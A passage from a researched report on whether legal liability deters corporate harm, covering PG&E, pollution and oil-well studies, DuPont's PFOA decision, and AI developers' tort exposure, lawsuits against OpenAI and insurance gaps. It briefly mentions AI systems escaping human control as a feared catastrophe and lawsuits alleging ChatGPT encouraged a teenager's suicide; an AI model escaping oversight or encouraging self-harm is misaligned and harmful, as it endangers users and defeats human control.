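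PG&E's position was different from the start, because millions of people cannot do without its electricity. It had already gone bankrupt in 2001, after California's electricity crisis, and customers paid much of the cost of its recovery. In September 2018, less than two months before the Camp Fire, California passed a law on the 2017 fires that required the commission to work out how much PG&E could pay without harming its customers. The company could collect the rest from them, even if it had been imprudent. The state had shown that it would limit shareholders' losses after a fire. The law came too late to explain decades of poor inspections, and the company could not have known in advance that lawmakers would help. But PG&E's managers in 2018 had more reason to expect a rescue than unlimited liability.

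The 2026 share prices show roughly how much investors valued the hope of a limit on liability. PG&E's shares lost about 26%, or roughly $10 billion, in the week when investors learned that the legislature would not reduce its liability. The law had not changed, so most of that loss was presumably the value of a reform that investors had been expecting. Poppe said of the company's own plans, "We were counting on legislative action this year." Shares rose when SB 492 died, perhaps because investors thought a more generous bill might follow. In late October, *Despite lame duck status, Newsom could take a final shot* (Walters, 2026) described continuing speculation that the governor would try again before leaving office in January.

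PG&E might also be able to limit its liability without the legislature. Its board has begun a review of the company's structure that may take 18 months, and T&D World reports that a legal reorganization could help at least some parts of the company get better credit ratings. If the reorganization did this by shielding those parts from fire claims, PG&E would have less to lose from the next fire. The company has not said it plans such a split, and the commission would probably have to approve one.

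## What do studies of other firms show?

Studies covering thousands of firms show that liability affects how safely companies operate. Industrial plants polluted more after a court ruling protected their parent companies from cleanup costs, and small oil producers broke fewer environmental rules once they had to insure against the damage they might do. But companies also respond to liability in ways that don't improve safety. Some pass their hazards to firms that could never pay for the harm, and others buy unrelated businesses to survive the claims.

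Researchers mostly chose these firms by industry or location, whether or not anything had gone wrong. In some studies, a firm's liability changed while the safety rules stayed much the same.

### When parent companies had less to lose

Large companies often own their factories through subsidiaries, which are legally separate firms. If a subsidiary goes bankrupt, the parent usually loses only what it invested. Under the Superfund law of 1980, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) can make polluters pay to clean up toxic sites, even long after the sites have closed. The average cleanup costs $43 million, more than many subsidiaries can afford.

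Until 1998, some federal appeals courts made a parent pay for an insolvent subsidiary's site if the parent had merely been able to control the subsidiary. That year the Supreme Court ruled in *United States v. Bestfoods* that a parent was liable as the site's operator only if it had run the site itself. The ruling reduced parents' liability in some parts of the country but changed little in others, where courts already followed a narrow rule.

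Akey and Appel (2020), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, used that difference to measure the effect of the protection. Their data covered 6,953 parent companies, averaging about three subsidiary plants each. In the five years after the ruling, plants in the newly protected regions increased their toxic releases into the ground by 5% to 9%, compared with plants elsewhere that had the same parent or used the same chemicals.

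The plants made 15% to 17% fewer pollution-reducing changes to their equipment and production processes. They did not detectably increase production or hiring. Most of the extra pollution came from subsidiaries in poor financial condition, where the parent's protection was most likely to matter.

This is good evidence for Shavell's theory that liability beyond a firm's assets does not deter the firm. The ruling removed only part of the liability, since each subsidiary still owed cleanup costs up to its own worth, which may explain why the effect is not larger. The main weakness is that the study compares plants that share a parent. If a company sent waste to a newly protected plant instead of burying it at another of its plants, the study would show an increase in pollution even though the total had not changed.

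### When small oil producers had more to lose

Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, studied a change in the opposite direction. A small oil or gas producer that contaminates land or water can often avoid paying for the damage by going bankrupt. In 2001 Texas began requiring producers to buy private insurance, which works much like a bond, to cover damage beyond their own assets. Insurers based their prices partly on a producer's finances and safety record, so a careless firm with little money had to pay for its risks in advance.

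The American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) compares violations of water-protection rules in the two years before the requirement with those in the two years after. Violations by small producers fell noticeably, while those by large producers did not change meaningfully. Better technology or stricter inspectors would probably have affected both groups, so the difference suggests that small producers had been taking risks because they did not expect to pay for the consequences.

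Some of the improvement came from firms that shrank or closed. Many small producers cut their output, and those with the worst environmental records left the industry. Larger firms with better records took over most of the lost production. This is good for groundwater, but the study is less informative about deterrence because the fall in violations came from both greater care by the firms that stayed and the departure of the worst offenders.

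The Texas result may also not apply to very rare disasters. Oil producers break water rules often enough for an insurer to judge them by their records. An insurer would have learned much less from PG&E's record before 2017 about the chance of a fire like the one that destroyed Paradise.

### Moving the danger to another company

If small firms escape liability more easily, large ones have a reason to leave dangerous work to them. *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards* (Ringleb and Wiggins, 1990) argued that companies were doing this with work that exposed people to diseases that take years to appear. A small company can handle a carcinogen for years, pay out its profits and close before anyone falls ill, and the larger company that buys its product never employs the workers who will later sue.

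One study looked at a wide range of hazardous industries between 1967 and 1980, when *Borel* and similar rulings expanded liability. As liability grew, small companies entered the more dangerous industries at a substantially higher rate, as one would expect if large firms were handing their riskiest tasks to small ones.

However, the number of small firms is only indirect evidence of that motive. *Taxation, Fines, and Producer Liability Rules* (Hamilton 1998) showed that greater liability can attract small firms even if every firm pays in full. If the harm from an accident rises faster than a factory's output, one large factory can do more damage than two half its size, so greater liability makes smaller factories cheaper to run than large ones. In one of the paper's examples, quadrupling the part of the harm that grows with output halves the most economical size for a firm. More firms then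 enter unless total sales also fall by half. Each firm's chance of an accident falls by about 29%, because all of them are paying for the harm they do. A rise in the number of small firms could therefore accompany either evasion or greater safety.

Data on spills help to separate these possibilities. *Accidents Waiting to Happen* (Austin and Alberini, 2001) compared states that had adopted strict liability for toxic pollution at different times. It found that strict liability made accidental releases less frequent and less severe, but only after allowing for the influence of a state's pollution on its choice of law. If states with many spills are more likely to adopt strict liability, a simple comparison makes the law look ineffective. The result depends on how well the model accounts for that choice.

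The number of small firms had not necessarily grown in response to strict liability, but those firms may have specialized in riskier processes. Alberini and Austin found in *Strict Liability as a Deterrent in Toxic Waste Management* that small firms caused a disproportionate share of spills of acids, ammonia and chlorine in states with strict liability. The liability rule made no detectable difference for halogenated solvents. Together, these results suggest that strict liability reduced spills overall but left some of the most dangerous work to the firms it affected least.

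More recent research follows hazards from one owner to the next. An oil or gas well that has stopped producing may contaminate groundwater or even explode if it isn't plugged. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman (2026), in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, found that wells earning little revenue were especially likely to change hands, and to go to companies with lower revenues. The study tracked hundreds of thousands of transfers in California, Texas, Colorado and Pennsylvania from 1992 to 2023, according to the Ford School of Public Policy's *Large, profitable oil and gas companies pass environmental risks to smaller, undercapitalized firms* (2026). Recently transferred wells were five percentage points less likely to be plugged than others.

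Transferred wells went on to produce about as much as other wells, not more, which makes it harder to attribute the lack of plugging to longer useful lives. A small company with low operating costs can sometimes keep an old well profitable after a large one would have shut it down. Sellers may still know things about a well's condition that the data do not show, so the wells they sold might have gone unplugged for longer under any owner.

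The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Too Liable To Regulate* (2026) describes how Diversified bought large numbers of aging wells from Chevron and EQT. The article argues that Diversified cannot afford to clean them up, while the sellers, which could, are no longer formally responsible. Creditors can challenge a sale meant to cheat them, but the Bankruptcy Code covers only sales made within two years before a bankruptcy filing, and a well may keep producing for much longer. Landowners have begun to sue, alleging that EQT offloaded wells that had stopped producing.

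Since January 2024, California has required a company that acquires a low-producing well to show that it can pay the full cost of cleanup. Carbon Tracker, a think tank that studies the financial risks of fossil fuels, found that transfers of such wells then fell substantially. This suggests that many companies had sold wells partly to escape the cleanup. The wells aren't necessarily safer now, because a company that can't sell an old well may leave it idle.

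### Buying unrelated businesses

A company whose workers have already breathed something dangerous still owes them for that exposure after selling the factory. *Growing Out of Trouble?* (Gormley and Matsa, 2011) examines what companies in that position do. Every few years, the U.S. government publishes a list of substances known or reasonably expected to cause cancer. When it adds a chemical, companies that use it have to warn their workers, but the listing itself does not require them to limit exposure. It mainly raises the chance that they will face large claims years later.

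The researchers combined these lists with a government survey of 4,490 workplaces, conducted in the early 1980s before the chemicals were listed. They identified 2,209 firms in industries where at least 7.5% of workers had been in contact with one of 121 newly listed chemicals, and compared these firms with 8,373 firms in similar industries that did not use the chemicals.

In the March 2010 draft, the assets of exposed firms grew an estimated 10% more than those of other firms. The extra growth came from exposed firms at high risk of bankruptcy, whose assets grew by 38% and sales by 48% relative to similar firms. Those at low risk did not grow any faster. About half of the asset growth came from acquisitions, often in industries where the buyer had no previous business. The buyers preferred companies that generated a lot of cash, and they paid more than other acquirers did.

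These purchases seem to have protected managers more than shareholders. A bankruptcy may end a chief executive's career, but a shareholder who owns many stocks can tolerate one. When an exposed firm announced an acquisition, its shares did about 1.3 percentage points worse than those of other buyers. Firms grew most, by nearly 35%, where shareholders had little power over management. Where shareholders had more power, firms did not grow but paid out more to them.

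Sick workers may have been better off with the self-interested managers. A company that buys a profitable business has more money to pay claims, and more to lose from future ones, than a company that gives its cash to shareholders. Giving the cash away moves a company closer to being judgment-proof, or unable to pay what courts award.

It is less clear whether the companies also protected their workers. Gormley and Matsa tested this only indirectly, by checking whether the new investment could have been safety equipment. Sales rose about as much as assets, so most of the investment was probably ordinary expansion, but firms could have improved ventilation at the same time for a small fraction of the cost. Gormley and Matsa also probably underestimated the response, because they knew which industries used a chemical but not which firms did, and some of the firms they counted as exposed had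 no exposed workers.

### DuPont and the price of delay

None of these studies shows whether managers who neglected a remote liability misjudged it or understood it well and decided that the risk was worth taking. Internal documents from the chemical company DuPont offer some evidence, though DuPont is another case that is famous because it ended badly.

From 1951 to 2013, DuPont used the chemical PFOA to make Teflon at a plant in West Virginia and released large amounts of it into the air, the ground and the Ohio River. PFOA does not break down in the environment, and it builds up in human blood. By 1981 DuPont knew that PFOA harmed animals and could pass from a pregnant woman to her fetus. In 1984 the company secretly tested tap water near the plant and found PFOA in it. Senior executives met that May to decide whether to stop using PFOA, keep using it but incinerate the waste, or carry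 on as before. They chose to carry on as before, and production more than doubled.

Shapira and Zingales (2017) calculated in *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?* whether this decision was good for DuPont's shareholders. A memo from the meeting estimated that an incinerator would cost $1 million to build and $1 million a year to run, which they converted to a single sum of $18.8 million in 1984 dollars. They then discounted what DuPont eventually paid over PFOA to 1984 at 9.8% a year, the interest rate on short-term government debt at the time.

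| Year | What DuPont paid | Value in 1984 |
|---|---|---|
| 1997 | $200,000 state fine | Less than $0.1 million |
| 2005 | $107 million to settle a class action, about $350 million for a health study and medical monitoring, and a $16.5 million federal penalty | $66 million |
| 2017 | $670 million to settle about 3,500 lawsuits | $31 million |

The total is about $97 million, which Shapira and Zingales round to $100 million. If *p* is the chance of being held liable, the incinerator was worth buying only if *p* × $97 million exceeded $18.8 million, which requires *p* to be above 19%. If DuPont's managers thought the chance was lower, shareholders were better off if the company polluted.

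Even with the delay, a manager who was certain that DuPont would have to pay, and knew when, would have bought the incinerator, because it cost only a fifth as much as the payments. But the delay meant that a moderate chance of avoiding the payments was enough to make polluting profitable. The next table shows how the break-even probability changes with the timing and size of the payments.

| When DuPont pays | Half as much | The actual amounts | Twice as much |
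|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years earlier | 15% | 8% | 4% |
| On the actual dates | 39% | 19% | 10% |
| 10 years later | 99% | 49% | 25% |
| 20 years later | Polluting always pays | Polluting always pays | 63% |

At this interest rate, delaying payment by about seven and a half years has the same effect as halving the penalty. Large payments in the distant future have little effect. Another $1 billion payment in 2030 would lower DuPont's break-even probability only from 19% to 17%. DuPont has also spun off the division that used PFOA, so its shareholders may bear even less of any future bill.

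Doubling the penalty may also deter less than the table suggests, because the table treats the chance of being caught as fixed, and DuPont could influence that chance. One of its lawyers held workshops for employees on how to avoid creating a paper trail about PFOA. A larger penalty makes such efforts more valuable, as it did for the cigarette companies.

Several of the calculation's assumptions are questionable. It assumes the incinerator would run forever, but DuPont stopped using PFOA in 2013. Correcting for this lowers the incinerator's cost to about $15 million and the break-even probability to 16%. It also assumes the incinerator would have prevented all the lawsuits, although DuPont had already been polluting for 33 years. If it would have prevented only half of the payments, the break-even probability is 39%. Using the 13.5% that long-term government bonds paid in May 1984 as the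 rate for both the payments and the incinerator gives a break-even probability of 27%. None of these changes alters the conclusion that polluting pays if the chance of being held liable is low enough.

DuPont argued at a 2017 trial that it had rejected the incinerator because burning PFOA might release a different toxic chemical. If so, the $18.8 million would have paid for a precaution that did not work. But documents from the time list cost as a reason, and the company's plans for the incinerator included ways to prevent that release.

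Society had much more to gain from the incinerator than DuPont did. Shapira and Zingales (2026) estimate the harm to the health of 70,000 nearby residents at $369 million in 1984 dollars, excluding environmental damage. If DuPont had expected to pay for all of this harm as it occurred, the incinerator would have been worth buying at any chance of liability above about 5%.

### Did DuPont misjudge the risk or accept it?

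DuPont's executives knew that lawsuits were possible. The 1984 memo said the "issue deciding further action is one of corporate image and of corporate liability." It predicted that the legal and medical departments would want to eliminate PFOA, but dismissed their view because they had "no incentive to take any other position." Later documents called PFOA the company's "number one legal issue" and possibly its "biggest tort issue."

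Shapira and Zingales found no document in which anyone at DuPont estimated the chance of liability. They argue that it must have been below 19%, because DuPont was held to account only through a series of unlikely events. The lawyer who exposed the company, Robert Bilott, normally defended chemical companies and took his first case against DuPont because of a family connection. West Virginia was one of the few states that let people sue for medical monitoring before they fell ill. DuPont's lawyers did not realize that their personal emails would be stored on company servers. And Bilott's side paid residents $400 each to take part in a health study, which gave scientists far more data than usual.

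This argument relies too much on hindsight. DuPont had a tiny chance of being caught in exactly this way, but it could have been caught in many others, and the relevant figure is the chance of it being caught in any way. In 2017 Shapira and Zingales pointed out that 3M, which had supplied the PFOA, had not been forced to pay damages in court. By May 2025, 3M had settled claims by New Jersey over PFOA and related chemicals.

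Their evidence on reporting is more persuasive. In 1991 the EPA offered reduced penalties to chemical companies that disclosed risks they should already have reported. Companies sent in 11,000 reports, four times as many as in the previous 15 years combined. This suggests they had been reporting at most about a fifth of the risks they knew about. Even after a risk was reported, a victim would still have had to find a lawyer, prove what caused the illness and win. A manager in 1984 could reasonably have put the chance of all this below 19%.

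Evidence also suggests that the executives misjudged the danger. The memo recorded a consensus that PFOA "does not pose a health hazard at low level chronic exposure," which the executives may have believed, but it omitted important findings about the chemical. DuPont had earlier moved women out of the unit that handled PFOA after two of seven babies born to workers there had birth defects, and it chose not to pay for studies that could have settled the question. If the executives did underestimate the danger, it was partly because the company had avoided finding out more.

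In 2017, Shapira and Zingales called DuPont's decision to pollute rational. In 2026, they wrote more cautiously that polluting "may very well have been" best for shareholders. The later wording fits the evidence better. Their calculation shows that a well-informed company could have made the same choice, but the documents do not show that DuPont made it by weighing the odds.

The statistical studies suggest that companies pay attention to remote liabilities, at least once the risk is public. Gormley and Matsa found that exposed firms began to grow in the year the government listed a chemical, long before most of the claims could arrive. Investors also reacted to the *Bestfoods* case, with share prices of the most affected parents rising about 1% around the time the Supreme Court heard the arguments. These results are averages, though, and could include many firms that paid no attention. Some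 companies never weigh the liability at all, as PG&E's scoring of its repair projects shows.

### What the studies agree on

Liability affected safety most where it put a firm's own money at stake. Texas producers broke fewer rules when they could no longer leave others to pay for the damage, and parent companies allowed more pollution when a court shielded their assets. The spill data also fit this pattern, since small firms with few assets to lose caused a disproportionate share of some kinds of accident in states with strict liability.

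There is less evidence that liability works better when firms would have to pay sooner. None of these studies compares similar firms that would have to pay at different times. The DuPont calculation shows how much delay should matter to a company that discounts the future at market rates, and the Texas insurance requirement worked partly by making firms pay before any damage occurred. Both results are consistent with an effect of timing, but neither isolates it.

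Most of the companies responded to liability, but not always by reducing harm, so the share that responded overstates how well liability works. Spinning off a division, selling an old well or buying a profitable company protects the people who make the decision without removing a carcinogen from a factory or plugging a leak. Companies are especially likely to choose such measures when most of the harm has already happened, because safer operation can then do little to reduce what they owe.

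## How does the exposure of AI developers compare?

Companies that build the most advanced AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, face no general cap on liability in the United States. The biggest of them have far more to lose than Johns-Manville or PG&E had, and much of the harm they might do would appear sooner than asbestos disease did. In those two respects, liability should deter them better. But the disasters that worry their own executives could cost more than any company is worth, and a developer that slows down to prevent one may fall behind its rivals.

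Those disasters include AI-assisted attacks on power grids, help with making biological weapons, and AI systems that escape human control. None has yet happened on a catastrophic scale. Most of the injury suits so far concern individuals who came to harm after talking to chatbots.

### The law at the end of 2026

Tort law, which lets injured people sue, applies to AI without any new statute. RAND's *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages*, a 2024 primer for developers and policymakers, analyzed how tort law might apply to a model that caused large-scale harm. Its lead author, Ketan Ramakrishnan, now a law professor at Yale, co-wrote a Lawfare article the same year arguing that developers already had considerable exposure if they were negligent and their systems hurt people or damaged property.

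*Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) concludes that negligence is still the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to developers. But courts and legislatures have filled in some of the details. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida ruled that a chatbot is a product in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a suit by the mother of a teenager who had killed himself. The ruling allowed the mother's product liability claims to go ahead. According to Futurism, the judge also doubted the companies' argument that a chatbot's output is speech. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling. Most states have yet to decide whether software is a product or a service.

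California has barred defendants from arguing that an AI system acted on its own. California and New York also require the leading developers to publish their safety protocols and report serious incidents. Neither state has capped what a developer might owe its victims.

In September 2024, Ramakrishnan wrote in The Wall Street Journal that tort law was the best way to regulate AI because dangerous capabilities had not yet emerged. He now says that they are emerging, and that liability alone is inadequate and in some ways perverse.

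The law has gaps. Product liability covers only what a company sells or distributes, so it would not apply to damage done by a stolen model, or by an escaped model that the developer had used only internally. Negligence can cover both cases, but it mainly covers physical injury and property damage, and it covers purely financial losses only in narrow circumstances. If an AI-assisted attack froze a payment system without damaging anything physical, many of the businesses that lost money might have no claim, which would limit the developer's liability much as a cap would.

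Causation is also hard to prove, because a plaintiff must show that the careless part of the developer's conduct caused the injury. If the developer skipped a safety test, the plaintiff must show that the test would have led it to fix the model or hold it back. Gabriel Weil, a law professor who favors strict liability, thinks this requirement will make it hard to hold developers liable, because nobody can trace a model's behavior through its inner workings. Ramakrishnan replies that courts often relax the requirement when it would shut out a whole class of victims. His leading example is asbestos, where workers with cancer could hardly have won against any manufacturer under the ordinary standard of proof. He may well be right, but courts loosened that standard decades after Johns-Manville had made its decisions about dust. A developer setting its safety budget today can only guess whether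 courts will do the same for AI.

Weil also argues that a developer cannot be found negligent for dangerous model behavior that current science cannot predict or prevent, because no precaution was available. Ramakrishnan answers that releasing a model despite such a risk can itself be negligent. He looked for a case in which a developer defended itself by calling its model's behavior unpredictable, and found none. The developers all said they had taken reasonable care.

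### The suits against OpenAI

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, is the main defendant. The family of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself, sued in August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him. A California judge grouped that suit with others to be handled together (Superior Court, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, 2026). In April 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss or pause another case, about a man who killed his mother and then himself (Daily Journal, *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*, 2026).

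State governments also sued OpenAI later that year, Florida in June and eight more states on October 14. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the eight coordinated and used the same outside lawyers but filed separately. The eight states accuse OpenAI of concealing ChatGPT's risks to public safety, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging It Misled the Public About ChatGPT's Safety* (Nagle, 2026). The federal government once made a similar accusation against cigarette companies. OpenAI replied that it had built industry-leading protections for young users and that no system can be perfect, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026).

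Texas sued both OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman (Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*). In the asbestos and wildfire cases, the managers who had saved money on safety rarely stood to lose their own money. Whether Altman will have to pay anything is unknown.

These suits may settle whether a chatbot is a product and how much proof of causation courts will require. They will offer less guidance on catastrophes, where there could be thousands of victims and the immediate wrongdoer might be a hacker or a terrorist.

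### How developers differ from the three industries

| | Asbestos makers | Cigarette makers | PG&E | AI developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delay before harm | 20 to 40 years | Decades | Hours, after years of neglect | Probably days to years |
| Tracing harm to one firm | Hard, since workers handled many firms' products | Easy to name the brand, hard to win on the cause | Usually easy | Easy with chat records, hard with freely released models |
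| Assets against possible loss | Johns-Manville had $1.1 billion against about $2 billion in claims | Enough for a $206 billion settlement over 25 years | About $30 billion in claims led to bankruptcy | Up to trillions, against losses that could be larger |
| Insurance | Cheap in the 1940s, unavailable by 1976 | No visible effect on decisions | Covered only part of a large fire | At most about $20 billion, with exclusions spreading |
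| Passing costs on | Little, for past sales | Yes, through a charge on each pack | Yes, if regulators found it prudent | Partly, through prices |
| Public rescue | No sign that firms expected one | States protected the firms after 1998 | Likely by 2018 | Possible but untested |
| Competition | Several makers, plus substitutes | A few firms that cooperated against lawsuits | None | Intense |

The shorter delay helps deterrence, because discounting reduces a payment much less when it is only a few years away. The people who took the risk will probably also still be running the company when it has to pay.

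Some AI harms, such as those that arise when large numbers of AI systems interact, could be slow and diffuse, though, more like asbestos disease than a wildfire. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, expects developers to escape liability for many harms from such interactions because nobody could attribute them to one company.

How easily a victim can trace a harm depends partly on how the developer releases its model. If customers reach the model through the developer's own servers, the developer can keep a record of what they did. In the Raine case, both sides can read the conversations. OpenAI says ChatGPT told the teenager to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had thought about suicide for years before he used the chatbot (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025)). As with smokers, the parties know which product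 was used but dispute whether it caused the harm.

If the developer instead lets anyone download the model, a criminal can run it privately, and the victims of a cyberattack may never learn which model the attacker used. Ramakrishnan points out that this rewards the riskier kind of release. Negligence law discourages it, because a jury might find such a release careless in itself.

### Could a developer pay?

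Trout examined whether AI developers could pay a sudden bill of $20 billion, roughly the most that any one company can insure. In 2025, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each had net assets in the hundreds of billions and could have paid, but most of the startups could not. He was unsure about OpenAI, whose assets were mainly software and staff.

OpenAI's annual revenue was $3.7 billion in 2024, and by November 2026 it was running at about $50 billion a year, according to Fortune. But The Next Web reported an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion on revenue of about $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. A $20 billion judgment would equal about two quarters of revenue at that rate, and OpenAI could probably pay it only if investors kept funding the company.

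The current suits may cost less than that. Meta recently settled similar claims by states, but sources disagree on the amount. *Eight States Sue OpenAI* says the states won $942 million from Meta, while Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *8 States sue OpenAI for child safety concerns* (2026) gives $16.7 billion and argues that OpenAI could now go bankrupt. The first figure is less than two weeks of OpenAI's revenue, and the second is about five months of it.

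A catastrophe could cost far more than $20 billion, a figure based on what insurers can cover, not on the damage AI might do. Ramakrishnan gives an example of a developer with $5 billion in assets, a model that might do $200 billion of damage, and a choice of three safety programs. The last two columns of the table follow from his figures and assume strict liability.

| Safety program | Cost | Chance of catastrophe | Total expected cost to society | Total expected cost to the developer |
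|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $4 billion | $100 million |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2.01 billion | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1.05 billion | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $400 million | $205 million |

The comprehensive program is best for society, but the basic one is best for the developer. Ramakrishnan argues that negligence gives the developer a reason to do more, since it owes nothing if it has taken reasonable care. In his example, the developer would adopt the advanced program if courts required it, because complying would cost $50 million, less than the $60 million it would otherwise expect to lose. But if courts required the comprehensive program, complying would cost $200 million, so the developer would return to the basic program and risk liability.

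A developer with more than about $38 billion to lose would buy the comprehensive program under either rule. Investors valued OpenAI at $300 billion in March 2025, so the leading developers already have good reason to pay for precautions that cost a few hundred million dollars, if they expect courts to hold them liable.

Delaying a release may be the most expensive precaution. Suppose a developer worth $500 billion could delay a model for three months to test it further, at a cost of $5 billion in lost business, and that a catastrophe would cost $5 trillion. For society, the delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than 0.1 percentage points. The developer's shareholders can lose only $500 billion, so for them it is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance by more than 1 percentage point. If they think the developer would have a 50% chance of escaping liability and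 surviving, that threshold rises to 2 percentage points.

Developers that wait risk falling behind their competitors. Trout thinks this competition distorts their decisions more than their inability to pay does, and asks whether Altman or Elon Musk would act much differently if the law made their companies keep $20 billion in cash for accidents. He argues that developers invest in safety where it improves the product, as when they try to stop chatbots from making things up, but preventing a rare catastrophe wins no customers. In a survey he cites, 70% of machine learning experts said safety research should have a higher priority.

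The Raine family alleges in their complaint that this pressure led Altman to move up the launch of the GPT-4o model to beat Google by one day, which squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into a week. No court has yet ruled on that claim.

Liability can even make a struggling developer less careful. Ramakrishnan describes a company that has already caused more harm than it can pay for but has not yet lost in court. It has little left to lose, so it may rush out a riskier product in the hope of earning enough to survive. The firms in Gormley and Matsa's study were also trying to outgrow a liability when they bought unrelated businesses in the face of cancer claims. A developer would be more likely to try to outgrow its liability by building more powerful AI.

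### What insurers will cover

Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a startup that insures AI, so he has a stake in the subject. He thinks the economy is largely uninsured against an AI catastrophe. Ordinary policies almost always exclude warlike acts, radiological harm and the failure of critical infrastructure, and several of the disasters people fear from AI fall into these categories. The policies also cap what the insurer pays for any single wrongful act.

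In 2025, most policies did not mention AI, and brokers generally expected them to cover smaller accidents, such as a chatbot giving false answers. That became less certain during 2026. Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, described insurers preparing to exclude AI. Rosanes (2026), in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*, found the market split in September, with no clear standard. By November, exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies, according to Lucas (2026), in *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI*. John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, warned that a broad exclusion could cause "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini (2026), in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out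 of AI?*, expects insurers and their customers to dispute what the new wording means.

These reports are mostly about businesses that use AI, not the companies that develop it, but developers could still be affected. Insurers helped drive asbestos out of American buildings by refusing to cover projects that contained it. A hospital or bank that cannot insure itself against AI's mistakes may buy less AI, or insist that the developer cover its losses. Microsoft, OpenAI and Adobe have already promised to protect business customers against copyright claims.

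A few insurers, including Chubb, Munich Re and several startups, have begun to sell cover for small and medium-sized AI accidents. If they charge more for unreliable models, developers will have a reason to make more reliable ones. But these policies don't cover catastrophes, so a developer's premiums don't reflect the risk of causing one.

### Are published risk assessments evidence?

AI executives describe the dangers of their technology in public, whereas asbestos and cigarette companies denied dangers they knew about. In 2023 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, estimated a 10% to 25% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe on the scale of human civilization. Sam Altman of OpenAI has described the worst case as "lights out for all of us."

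Developers also publish safety test results and let outsiders check some of their work. Anthropic announced in October 2026 that it had given six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, access much like its own staff's. OpenAI announced similar agreements with METR and three other organizations in November. Managers at these companies would find it hard to claim after a disaster that nobody had warned them.

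Such documents can help either side in court. A risk assessment that names a danger shows that the company knew about it, which can support a claim for punitive damages if the company released the model anyway and the danger came about. But it can also show that the company looked for dangers and dealt with them, as reasonable care requires. In the Raine case, OpenAI defends itself by citing the thoroughness of its testing and the safety scorecard it published for GPT-4o. The family relies on the same testing, which it says the company rushed.

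Under the first argument, a developer has a reason to test and publish less. Ramakrishnan expects many developers to feel this incentive, and thinks it matters more for AI than for cars or chemicals. Regulators can make manufacturers of those products test them and disclose the results, but nobody has comparable authority over AI developers. Outsiders also get much of their information about the most advanced models from the developers. He doubts that strict liability would solve the problem, because evidence that a company knew of a danger would still expose it to punitive damages.

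Developers also have reasons to publish. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) suggests that the industry's voluntary safety standards may already define reasonable care in a negligence case. If so, a developer that tested less than its rivals would look careless, and its lawyers could argue for more testing, whereas tobacco lawyers generally argued for less. The California and New York laws also require developers to publish something, although developers still have much freedom over which tests to run and how hard to look for problems.

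So far there is little direct evidence that fear of lawsuits has made developers test or publish less. Nobody has found an AI company memo like the one in which Liggett's general counsel warned of "infinite liability." That proves little, since such documents usually come out in litigation, and the asbestos letters took more than 40 years to surface. Trout cites news reports that leading developers rushed their tests for dangerous capabilities or ran them only after releasing a model, but competition explains this at least as well as fear of lawsuits does.

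There is some evidence against a strong effect. OpenAI agreed to admit its outside assessors about a month after the eight states sued it, when a company guided only by fear of lawsuits would have kept them out. But OpenAI was under public pressure to be more open, so fear of lawsuits may still have influenced it, though less than other motives did.

If liability does distort what developers disclose, the effect may show up in the details of those disclosures. OpenAI can redact confidential information from its assessors' reports and ask them to delay publication, and Anthropic can require narrow redactions. Both need some power of this kind, at least to avoid publishing instructions for an attack, but a lawyer worried about liability could also use it. Ramakrishnan adds that outside testers have strong reasons not to offend the developers, which can withdraw the testers' access.

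### Where the comparison breaks down

An AI developer's shareholders are more exposed than a utility's in two respects. First, California could not do without PG&E, so the company had good reason to expect a rescue, but if one AI developer failed, most of its customers could switch to another. Second, no regulator sets an AI developer's prices to cover its costs. A developer that alone had to pay for a disaster could not easily raise its prices, because its rivals would not have the same expense.

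That could change as governments come to depend on particular models. Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, has agreed with OpenAI to run one of its models on a laboratory supercomputer. Trout thinks it increasingly likely that the government would protect the industry after a disaster, perhaps with loans or contracts. He also notes that the opposite could happen. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant brought a public and regulatory backlash that badly hurt the whole American nuclear industry. Fear of a similar backlash gives AI developers a reason to be careful even without the threat of lawsuits, but it is a weak reason because each company would bear only part of the damage it did to the industry. Ramakrishnan expects that even if a company were rescued, its executives would generally lose far more than the rescuers would compensate for, including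 their reputations and influence.

AI catastrophes also lack the records that insurers normally use to set prices, such as the deaths of asbestos workers or an oil producer's past violations. Insurers sometimes model rare events such as terrorist attacks, and Trout finds that they can usually price a danger they have identified, even when its odds are uncertain. They do badly with dangers that nobody has thought of. Policymakers lack such records too, so *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) had to rely on the opinions of 24 experts to find out which legal measures might prevent an AI catastrophe.

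Without a record, each developer must estimate the danger for itself. Trout points out that the first one to release a dangerous model is likely to be the one that most underestimated the risk. Raising the penalty does little to deter a company that thinks a disaster will not happen.

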